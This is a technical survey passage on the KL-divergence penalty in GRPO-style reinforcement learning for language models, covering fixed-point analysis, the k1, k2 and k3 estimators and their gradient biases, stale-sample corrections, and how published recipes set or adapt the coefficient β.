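The closed-form optimum assumes that the reward enters the objective at its original scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the balance between correct and wrong outputs. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect by treating training as a series of rounds. Each round computes the advantages from the previous policy and then finds the exact optimum for those advantages. If p is the success rate after the previous round, the new odds of success are

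s/(1 − s) · exp( 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)) )

where ε is a small stabilising constant. The square root is essentially the standard deviation of the reward, so the formula is the earlier one with β replaced by β times the standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least halves the effective penalty.

With a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 1, the standard deviation starts at 0.4 and the exponent is 2.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 3.05, which is a success rate of 0.75. Over the next four rounds the success rate falls to 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and it settles just above 0.68. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would have been 0.40.

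A *fixed point* is a success rate that another round leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than the reference model's success rate, but there can be more than one, and a success rate of 1 is almost always among them. This example has fixed points at 0.68, about 0.935 and 1, and the middle one is unstable. A policy that starts a little below 0.935 falls back to 0.68, while one that starts at 0.95 rises to 0.96, 0.98 and 0.995, and then almost to 1. A policy that is already close to saturation stays there because the standard deviation shrinks as failures become rare, which also shrinks the effective penalty.

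However, the fixed point at 1 depends on very large groups, because the recursion uses the exact standard deviation, which can be arbitrarily small. In a group of eight with both right and wrong outputs, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, its value when only one output is wrong. Repeating the calculation for groups of eight gives a single fixed point, at about 0.62. This difference matters only when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, both calculations give a success rate very close to 1.

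Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for one pass through GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. On the 1,319 test questions, with 50 samples for each, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few questions tracked individually, the success rate rose quickly to 1 on some and oscillated on others. It hardly changed on questions that the starting model never solved.

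This result shows that GRPO raised the success rate, but it is weak evidence for the predicted fixed points. At β = 0.1 the exponent in the recursion is at least about 20, which multiplies the odds of success by roughly 500 million or more. Even a question that the starting model solved once in a million attempts should end with a success rate above 99%. The observed average was far lower, and Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The run also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the outputs in a group very similar and reduces the number of mixed groups. A longer run with β near 1 would be a better test, because the theory then predicts success rates well below 1.

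### GRPO's own penalty

The results so far assume that training follows the exact gradient of the KL divergence from policy to reference. GRPO's code uses an estimate whose gradient is different. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that on fresh samples it matches the gradient of the divergence in the other direction, from reference to policy. They then derive the stationary policy, meaning one that further training leaves unchanged:

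π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − a(y)/β )

where a(y) is the expected advantage of output y, measured against the policy's average. Where the usual optimum multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, this one multiplies it by 1/(1 − a/β). For a prompt with one correct and one wrong answer, they solve the equation for groups of two and for very large groups. With a reference success rate of 0.2, their formulas give these success rates:

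| β | Closed-form optimum | GRPO's penalty, groups of two | GRPO's penalty, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | nearly 1 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

The exponential in the closed-form optimum makes errors vanish extremely quickly as β falls. Under GRPO's penalty, errors shrink only in proportion to β for groups of two, and to β² for very large groups. At β = 0.04, about 3% of outputs at GRPO's balance point are wrong with groups of two and about 1.2% with groups of eight, compared with one in 18 billion under the closed-form optimum. So GRPO's penalty can bring back a measurable number of the reference model's mistakes.

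Correct outputs keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the reference model. They all have the same expected advantage, so the equation scales their probabilities by the same factor.

Vojnovic and Yun also show how to recover the usual objective by multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's, and no longer dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. Their analysis ignores clipping and, like Mroueh's recursion, assumes the policy can be any distribution.

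### When the policy cannot reach the optimum

A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that this can change the outcome completely. The paper first notes that language models give every possible output some probability, including the wrong ones, while the filtered reference gives wrong outputs none. The KL divergence from any language model policy to the filtered reference is therefore infinite, so training cannot minimise it directly.

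This does not by itself weaken the penalty's pull. The closed-form optimum also gives wrong outputs some probability, so its distance from the policy is finite, and at small β it is almost identical to the filtered reference. The difficulty arises when the network cannot represent that optimum. With a small β, the objective then ranks the policies it can represent almost entirely by success rate.

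One of the paper's examples compares two policies on a task with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The first policy is close to the filtered reference and succeeds 93% of the time. The second puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output and succeeds 98% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, even though it has lost most of the reference model's variety.

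The paper also includes a toy model trained on three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it cannot learn this rule in general, but it can satisfy it reliably by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, 97% of its probability was on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, 97% was on one of them. The filtered reference gives about 49% of its probability to the other six correct sequences, which the model had nearly stopped producing.

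The same model could have come closer to the filtered reference than it did in training. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. At small β, the trained policy was about 0.67 from the filtered reference, while the best policy found for this type of model was 0.37 away.

Even with enough context to represent the filtered reference, the model still collapsed when β was small and training started from the reference model, because the steep reward gradient early in training drove it toward a single answer. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the collapse. The endpoint therefore depends on the training path as well as the objective.

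A real language model is far more flexible than this toy model, and nobody has measured how closely one can match its own filtered reference. The experiments also kept the reward active throughout, so they did not test how a penalty affects a policy whose reward has already saturated. They do show that the policy with the highest objective value may be narrow, in which case the penalty would not widen it.

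*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which shares an author with *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also treats the filtered reference as a sound target and attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the divergence. It uses a family of other divergences to train toward this target. On theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, some of these kept much more variety while improving on the starting model's precision.

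Restoring the reference model's ratios also requires the rewards to be equal. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent a policy from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best by a large enough multiple of β. The theorem does not apply when the two rewards are exactly equal, so it is consistent with the filtered reference.

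But when β is small, even a tiny difference in success rate can move the policy far from the reference model. Suppose one strategy succeeds 99.9% of the time and another 99.0%, and training cannot remove the remaining errors from either. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's ratio of the first strategy's probability to the second's by exp(0.009/β). That factor is 1.25 at β = 0.04, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged, and about 8,100 at β = 0.001, which nearly eliminates the second strategy.

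## Does the penalty as coded pull toward the reference or add noise?

GRPO's penalty has a different balance point from the closed-form optimum because its code differentiates an estimate of the KL divergence. Other training code handles the estimate differently, and the penalty can pull the policy toward the reference model, push it away, or add only noise. The effect depends mainly on which formula estimates the divergence and whether the estimate goes into the reward or the loss.

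### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. It could sum over the vocabulary at each position, but this takes a lot of memory, so most implementations use only the tokens that the policy sampled.

A blog post by John Schulman, who co-developed PPO, popularised two estimators, k1 and k3. For a sampled output or token y they are

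k1 = ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. k3 adds the term π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because weighting π_ref/π by π and summing gives the sum of π_ref, which is 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives this proof for a single token. Both estimators are therefore unbiased, meaning their averages equal the true divergence.

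In the earlier example with two correct styles, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. For the first style, k1 is 0.588 and k3 is 0.143. For the second, k1 is −1.609 and k3 is 2.391. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, k1 and k3 both average 0.368 nats.

Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and varies much less when the policy is near the reference. At probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.10 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. The difference in variability disappears farther from the reference, and at 0.9 and 0.1 the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.67. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives a more extreme case, which samples from a narrow bell curve and measures its divergence from a wide one. Over four runs of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7,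 while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. In theory, the variance of k3 is infinite in this case.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. When the policy changes, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons: the value of k for each output changes, and so does the frequency of each output. The full gradient has a term for each:

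∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π ]

If the code puts k in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because the outputs are already fixed. If the code subtracts k from the reward, it treats k as a plain number, and the policy gradient supplies only the second term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) works through both placements for k1 and k3.

When k1 is used as a term in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π, which doesn't depend on the reference model because that model is fixed. The average of this gradient over samples from π is Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

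With k1 in the reward, the second term is E[ ln(π/π_ref) · ∇log π ]. The first term is zero, so this is the full gradient of the KL divergence from policy to reference.

**k3 in the loss.** This is GRPO's choice. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π, and the average is −Σ π_ref · ∇log π. That is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reversed divergence behind the balance point that Vojnovic and Yun derived. (Papers disagree about which direction to call "reverse", so the labels are unreliable.)

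Placing k3 in the reward gives the gradient ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π). The reward and loss terms must add up to the full gradient, ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the loss term is ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The table applies these formulas to the two-style example. Each entry is the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first style's logit, before multiplying by β. A positive entry lowers the first style's probability, which moves the policy back toward the reference model's even split.

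| Policy's probability of the first style | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.097 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.44 |

Once both styles earn the maximum reward, only the penalty's gradient changes the policy. With k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, the policy moves back toward the reference model, but with k1 in the loss, it takes random steps that average to zero. This noise does not shrink as the policy nears the reference, because every sampled output always gets the same weight, β. Adam may also enlarge the steps once the reward gradient has been absent for long enough.

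With k3 in the reward, the policy in this example moves further from the reference. When the policy gives the common style a probability of 0.9 and the rare one 0.1, the code subtracts 0.14β from the reward of the common style and 2.39β from the reward of the rare one, so the update makes the rare style rarer. This does not happen for every pair of distributions. If the reference gives the first style a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.3, the penalty pulls the policy weakly back toward the reference.

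Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tested the penalty without any reward. Their policy chose among 100 options and started away from its reference. They trained it only to reduce the divergence, with four samples per step. The full gradient reduced the divergence, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the divergence grew, which they attribute to random drift.

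### Rare tokens carry most of GRPO's pull

The two working configurations differ greatly in how they apply the pull toward the reference, which the average gradient doesn't show. In both, each sampled token gets a weight that multiplies ∇log π. A positive weight makes the token less likely and a negative one more likely.

| Change in the token's probability, reference to policy | Weight with k3 in the loss, 1 − π_ref/π | Weight in the true gradient, ln(π/π_ref) |
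|---|---|---|
| Raised from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Lowered from 0.5 to 0.01 | −49 | −3.9 |

The k3 weight, 1 − π_ref/π, never exceeds 1 however far training has promoted a token, but its magnitude has no limit for a suppressed token. Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 in the loss restrains promoted tokens too weakly, especially late in training, and can cause explosive updates when the policy samples a suppressed one. Near the reference, the k3 weight almost equals the logarithmic weight because it is a first-order approximation of it.

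These weights describe single updates rather than the average pull, since adding a constant to every weight would leave the average gradient unchanged (∇log π averages to zero). In the two-style example, k3 in the loss pulls harder on average than the true gradient. When the first style has a probability of 0.99, k3's average pull is 0.49, against 0.05 for the true gradient. But 99% of k3's pull comes from outputs in the second style, which the policy produces 1% of the time. A group of eight has no outputs in the second style 92% of the time, and the average pull in those groups is only 0.005.

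After saturation, GRPO's penalty is therefore usually weak, with an occasional large correction when the policy samples something it has almost stopped producing. If the second style's probability fell to one in a million, its weight would be about −500,000, but a normal run might never sample it. Many recipes also cap the size of the whole gradient, which would shrink these corrections more than ordinary updates.

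### Effects on later tokens

GRPO applies k3 separately at each token of the policy's output, moving the policy's next-token distribution toward the reference model's. Shah and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and learns to match a teacher's predictions at each step, with the reference model as the teacher. When no reward gradient is left, GRPO distills the reference model back into the policy at a strength set by β.

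A token-level penalty misses part of the full gradient, because an early token affects which tokens come later. In the full gradient, the weight on token t is the sum of the log-ratios from t to the end of the output. Suppose the first token chooses between two methods, and the policy still chooses with the reference model's probabilities. Its later tokens have drifted 5 nats from the reference under method A and not at all under method B. A token-level penalty corrects only the later tokens of method A, while the full gradient also makes the policy choose method B more often.

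Tang and Munos add that differentiating the token-level k3 loss does not give the gradient of any sequence-level divergence they know of. The loss measures divergence from reference to policy at each position, but the policy generates the text before that position.

A third estimator, k2 = ½ · ( ln(π/π_ref) )², is a biased estimate of the divergence, unlike k1, but differentiating it gives ln(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, the same weight on ∇log π as putting k1 in the reward. Tang and Munos derive this, as do Liu and colleagues, who recommend k2 for code that keeps the penalty in the loss. However, Liu and colleagues' proof treats the whole output as a single action. Applied token by token, k2 also misses each token's effect on later tokens.

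The difference between k3 and the correct token-level gradient depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with β = 0.001. Because the policy stayed close to the reference, the two gave similar rewards at the same divergence. Using k1 in the loss gave the lowest reward at the same divergence, as expected from a penalty that doesn't pull the policy toward the reference.

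They then used only the KL term to distil a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence from policy to reference, and sequence-level gradients reduced it faster, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Like a saturated run, this experiment had no reward signal, but its two models started far apart, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning starts out identical to its reference. The measure also favours the correct gradient, because k3 in the loss minimises the divergence from reference to policy instead.

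### Training runs with each configuration

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with β at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They made one update per batch, so every update used fresh samples. They subtracted a baseline when computing advantages but did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

With k1 in the loss, Llama training became unstable at every non-zero β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at one smaller value, which the paper's text gives as 0.3 but a figure caption gives as 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like the run with no penalty. A zero-mean term should have this effect, because it adds noise that is harmless unless it is large enough to disrupt training.

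With k3 in the reward, both models partly or completely collapsed at every non-zero β. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance may be responsible. In the two-style example, the penalty can discourage the outputs that would bring the policy back toward the reference, which is a more specific possible explanation.

The other two configurations were stable. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on two mathematics tests and on three college science tests outside the training domain.

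| Configuration | MATH-500 | MATH² | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, β = 0.05 | 64.0% | 36.4% | 50.8% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
| k3 in the loss, β = 0.05 | 61.3% | 33.7% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| k1 in the reward, β = 0.1 | 61.4% | 34.6% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 51.7% |
| k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 | 58.8% | 32.0% | 35.0% | 28.6% | 42.5% |
| Before training, no chat template | 43.0% | 22.6% | 28.2% | 25.0% | 39.8% |

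At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on the mathematics tests and 19% on the science tests. For Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (16%) than in science (4%). Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default.

But the penalty's strength can differ between estimators at the same β. Lower coefficients gave better scores in both configurations, so an estimator that pulls less hard would also look better. In the Qwen results, k1 at β = 0.1 and k3 at β = 0.05 are within about two points of each other on every test, so switching estimators helped about as much as halving β. Strength alone explains the Llama results less well, because k1 at 0.1 scored higher than k3 at 0.05 on MATH-500 (46.2% to 41.9%) but lower on chemistry (47.6% to 51.2%). A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each estimator. The science tests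 also have no result for a model trained without a penalty, so they cannot show whether either penalty preserved knowledge that would have been lost without one.

Another experiment in the paper kept the k3 estimator but changed the gradient by putting k3 in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both terms of the gradient, so it should remove the bias. With Qwen at β = 0.1, after 150 steps, it scored 59% on biology and 60% on MATH-500, compared with 44% and 59% for k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 only in the reward caused collapse, but adding it there improved the results when k3 was also in the loss. This is good evidence that the missing term matters, though adding it may also weaken the overall pull, as it does in the two-style example.

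Liu and colleagues found that even a penalty with the right gradient can hurt performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on fresh samples with β = 0.5, which is very large for a reasoning recipe. The table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Penalty | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 |
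| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 |
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 |

The model trained with k1 in the loss scored close to the one trained without a penalty. The k2 and k3 penalties removed much of the gain from training, especially in general reasoning. The k2 penalty kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and its rewards varied less. The pattern was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 41.4 in mathematics without a penalty, 41.8 with k1, 29.6 with k2 and 31.4 with k3. At that size, the run with k1 in the loss also suddenly drifted away from the reference late in training.

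The reward was active throughout all three groups' reinforcement-learning runs. The runs therefore show which code restrains a policy while it is still learning, but they don't measure how far the same code would pull the policy back toward the reference after the reward saturates.

### Stale samples and the missing weight

So far the samples have come from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, they come from the slightly older π_old. GRPO's reward term corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π/π_old, but its KL term has no such factor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, identify this as an error and replace k3 with

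ρ · k3

Suppose the batch came from a policy with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and one update has moved the current policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Without the importance weight, the average pull of k3 in the loss is 0.47, compared with 0.40 on fresh samples. It is larger because the batch overrepresents the rare style, which has the largest pull per sample.

The correction matters even when the samples are fresh. The ratio ρ is then 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating ρ · k3 gives both terms of the full gradient, k3 · ∇log π + ∇k3. In the two-style example, including the ratio changes the pull at 0.9 from 0.40 to the correct 0.20. Vojnovic and Yun used the same correction to recover the usual objective. Shah and colleagues note that it corrects the gradient at each token but leaves out the effect on later tokens.

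Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with objectives derived this way. Two versions finished at 57% and 59% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.5% for GRPO and 54% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. These versions also changed the clipping and regularly updated the reference model, so the comparison supports the whole recipe but doesn't isolate the effect of the missing weight.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar correction that also clips the ratio. They convert the loss into its equivalent weight on ∇log π, then treat that weight like an advantage in the code.

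When samples are stale, k1 in the loss adds a bias as well as noise. Its gradient averages to zero only over samples from the current policy. Over samples from π_old, minimising k1 lowers the probability of the outputs in the batch, which pushes the policy away from π_old. In the example above, the force on the first logit is −0.02, in the same direction as the previous update. This may be why, with four updates per batch, all of Shah and colleagues' Qwen runs with k1 in the loss collapsed at every non-zero β.

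Shah and colleagues also tested much staler samples. In asynchronous training, some processors generate outputs while others update the policy. This saves time, but the outputs come from an older policy. They trained with a lag of about ten updates, β = 0.005, and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target.

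Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It remained stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, which reached 66.4% and 63.7% on MATH-500, respectively. Neither of these two penalties has an exactly correct gradient when the samples are stale, so an approximate pull toward a fixed model was enough to keep training stable here.

### Which objections are about the code?

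Some complaints that the KL penalty only adds noise are correct for particular implementations. When k1 is used in the loss, the penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, so a run that gains nothing from it isn't evidence about whether a penalty that pulls toward the reference would help. The collapses with k3 in the reward, GRPO's spikes on suppressed tokens and the missing weight on stale samples are also implementation problems. These problems may not show up in the training log, because k1 and k3 can both estimate the divergence accurately even when their gradients don't match the gradient of that divergence.

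The objection that the penalty holds the policy back applies even when the penalty is coded correctly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, k2 had the correct token-level gradient and still removed much of the improvement from training. Shah and colleagues also got better results from smaller coefficients when k1 was in the reward. The Skywork run also supports this, because the penalty brought the policy back almost to the reference model, and zero-mean noise would not steadily reduce the distance.

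Even a correctly coded penalty has some sampling noise. Tang and Munos reduced it by subtracting from each output's log-ratio a baseline computed from the other outputs in the batch, which made their distillation runs learn faster. Sampling more outputs per prompt also reduces the noise but takes more compute. The noise averages out, leaving a real pull toward the reference.

Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward, but they tested it without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, that division would cancel β in every all-correct group, as described earlier. Developers who keep the division can leave the penalty in the loss and use k2 or the weighted k3, which give the correct token-level gradient and let β set the penalty's strength.

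## How is the penalty's strength set, and what is done when it takes over?

When the code gives the penalty a correct gradient, its strength depends on β, which is the extra reward needed to offset the penalty for moving one nat further from the reference model. With a 0/1 reward, moving one nat must raise the success rate by ten percentage points if β = 0.1, but only by a tenth of a percentage point if β = 0.001.

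The closed-form optimum reflects this tradeoff. On the earlier prompt, which the reference model solves 20% of the time, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the success rate by 25 percentage points and the KL divergence from the reference model by 0.36 nats. The gain is about 0.7 of reward per additional nat, which is between the old and new values of β.

### Why published values are hard to compare

Papers usually report β as a bare number, but its meaning depends on how the code scales the reward and how it measures distance.

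Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so their β is the number of standard deviations of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI paper, fixed only the average, so that human-written summaries had a mean score of zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens the penalty relative to the task reward as success rates approach 100%. With a 0/1 reward, large groups and β = 0.04, the penalty per nat is equivalent to 0.02 of task reward on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.004 on one that it solves 99% of the time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subtracts the group mean but leaves out the division. With the same β, the penalty is then 0.04 per nat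 on both prompts, which is twice as much on the first and ten times as much on the second.

KL distances are also hard to compare, because some logs show the KL divergence of a whole output and others show the average per token. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style allowed up to 10 nats for a 24-token output, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over 32,768 tokens, the same total would be about 0.0003 nats per token.

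Averaging the KL over tokens does not always change the penalty per nat. GRPO divides both the reward term and the KL term by the output's length, so β is still the penalty for each nat of KL summed over the whole output, even though the logged KL is an average. If the code instead subtracts an average KL from the reward for the whole output, each nat in a 1,000-token output lowers that reward by a thousandth of β.

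Length also matters when the penalty is in the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning models, notes that PPO sums the penalty over all tokens, which may discourage long outputs. If a policy has drifted by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.04, the total penalty is 0.4 for a 1,000-token output but 4 for a 10,000-token output, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. GRPO's loss does not push the policy toward shorter outputs in this way, because it leaves out each token's effect on the rest of the output.

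Documented values of the KL coefficient, β, vary widely. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of long reasoning in small models, used 0.0001, while *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, used 0.1. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with software tools, kept the KL term in its formula but set β to 0. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varied β during training. The software library open-instruct applies a fixed 0.05 in the loss, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

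| Work | Reward | Placement of the penalty | Outputs | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | learned, variance 1 | reward | 24 tokens | adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | learned, variance 1 | reward | up to 75 tokens | 0.03 and 0.1 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | learned, human summaries average 0 | reward | short summaries | 0.05 |
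| *DeepSeekMath* | learned, divided by group spread | loss | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | rules, divided by group spread | loss | up to 32,768 tokens | 0.001 |
| *Through the Valley* | 0/1, divided by group spread | loss | up to 8,192 tokens | 0.0001 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0/1 or partial credit, divided by group spread | loss | about 8,000 tokens, later 16,000 | 0.0001 |
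| Lin and colleagues | 0/1, divided by group spread | loss | up to 3,072 tokens | 0.01 to 0.018 |
| *ReviewGuard* | GRPO advantages | loss | reviews of papers | 0.1 |
| *DeepTool* | GRPO advantages | loss | reasoning with tools | 0 |

Accounting for the conventions shrinks some of the differences. Between *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1*, β fell by a factor of 40 while the output limit grew by a factor of 32. If the drift per token were the same, a full-length output would therefore have a similar total penalty in both. DeepSeek does not give this as its reason for the change.

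### Sweeps and distance budgets

The most direct way to choose β is to train with several values and compare the results. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on learning from human preferences, tried ten values and kept the other settings fixed. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty and −2.77 at β = 0.1. It peaked at −1.85 at β = 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at β = 0.4.

In theory, a penalty can only lower the highest reward a policy can reach. The paper attributes the poor scores at low β to unstable training, so here the penalty helped the optimiser get closer to a good policy. But each score came from 400 outputs at the end of a run, and the other settings came from the best earlier run, which may favour the coefficient used in that run.

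The best KL coefficient differs between setups. In OpenAI's sweep for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02, a tenth of the best value in *SuperHF*. In the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues, the smallest non-zero coefficient scored best.

A β chosen by a sweep may not suit a longer run. A sweep compares scores after a fixed number of steps, usually while the reward still supplies a gradient. A β that makes little difference during those steps could still change the policy's style over thousands more steps on problems it has already solved. To choose β for that period, developers would have to continue each run past saturation and measure something other than the training reward.

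Another approach is to decide how far the policy may move from the reference model and look for a β that produces that distance. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports choosing β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a KL range that its authors thought reasonable. They used 0.02 for most runs and tried 0.01 and 0.03 earlier in the project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, β = 0.05 produced KL distances of 14 to 19 nats.

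A fixed β doesn't guarantee a particular distance, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore fixed a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

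The target KL was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive writing. Suppose the target is 6, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the clipping reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the measured KL were 6.3, the error would be 0.05 and β would rise by 0.5%. Because no update can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

Adjusting the penalty coefficient β to keep the divergence near a target predates its use in language-model training. Lambert explains that an early version of PPO doubled or halved β when the divergence moved too far from the target.

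### The controller after saturation

The controller's formula includes the measured KL and the target but not the reward, so its behavior after the reward saturates depends on whether the measured KL is above or below the target. The following cases are calculations from the formula, not results from training runs.

If the policy's KL from the reference is below the target, the controller lowers β to let the policy move further away. But the reward gradient that would move it is gone, so the KL stays below the target and β keeps falling. When the KL is at least 20% below the target, β shrinks by 2% at every update. At this rate, β falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 updates and to 0.004% after 500.

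β then shrinks until the penalty has little effect. With plain gradient steps, the penalty's combined strength over all remaining updates equals that of only 50 updates at the current β, because β shrinks geometrically. This limits how much of the policy's style the penalty can restore. The decay also causes a problem if the developers later add harder prompts and the reward gradient returns. After 500 updates of decay, β needs about 510 updates of maximum growth to recover, and the policy may move well past the target in the meantime.

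If the policy is further from the reference model than the target allows, the controller raises β, which could undo correct behaviour. Suppose the reference model solves every training prompt 1% of the time and the policy has learned to solve them all. Producing only correct outputs requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats. With a target of 2 nats, the controller keeps raising β until some wrong outputs return. The highest success rate possible within 2 nats is about 58%, which corresponds to β = 0.2. Starting from β = 0.001, the controller could reach that value in about 270 updates.

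As shown earlier, a fixed β of 0.001 would not bring back those errors. With a controller, the developers set a target distance from the reference model and accept whatever β is needed to maintain it. This can be reasonable when a learned reward is reliable only near the reference model. With a reliable 0/1 reward, however, the distance needed for correctness varies from prompt to prompt, and a single target may be too small for the hardest ones.

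Adaptive control has since become less common. Lambert reports that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β, and that many reasoning recipes use no KL term. TRL, a widely used training library, once included Ziegler's controller but removed it in a rewrite.

### Coefficients that change with time, accuracy or domain

A schedule changes the penalty coefficient β without measuring anything. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests one that divides the initial β by i in the i-th round of training, so the penalty per nat of KL in the fifth round is a fifth of what it was in the first. If the reward saturates late in the run, the penalty is already weak and pulls the policy back more slowly.

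*EXPO* does the opposite and strengthens the penalty as accuracy rises. Its rule is

β = 0.02 · (1 + tanh(a)) / 2

where a is the average accuracy over the current batch and tanh is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 0.76 as a goes from 0 to 1. The coefficient is 0.010 when every output is wrong, 0.0146 at 50% accuracy and 0.0176 when every output is correct.

Lin and colleagues argue that the reference model is a poor guide on batches where the policy mostly fails, so the policy should be free to move away from it. On batches where the policy succeeds, they want a stronger penalty to suppress overfitting and preserve what the policy has learned. But the policy's accuracy does not measure how good the reference model is. A policy may succeed because training has moved it away from the reference, and a stronger penalty could then undo the behaviour that produced the success.

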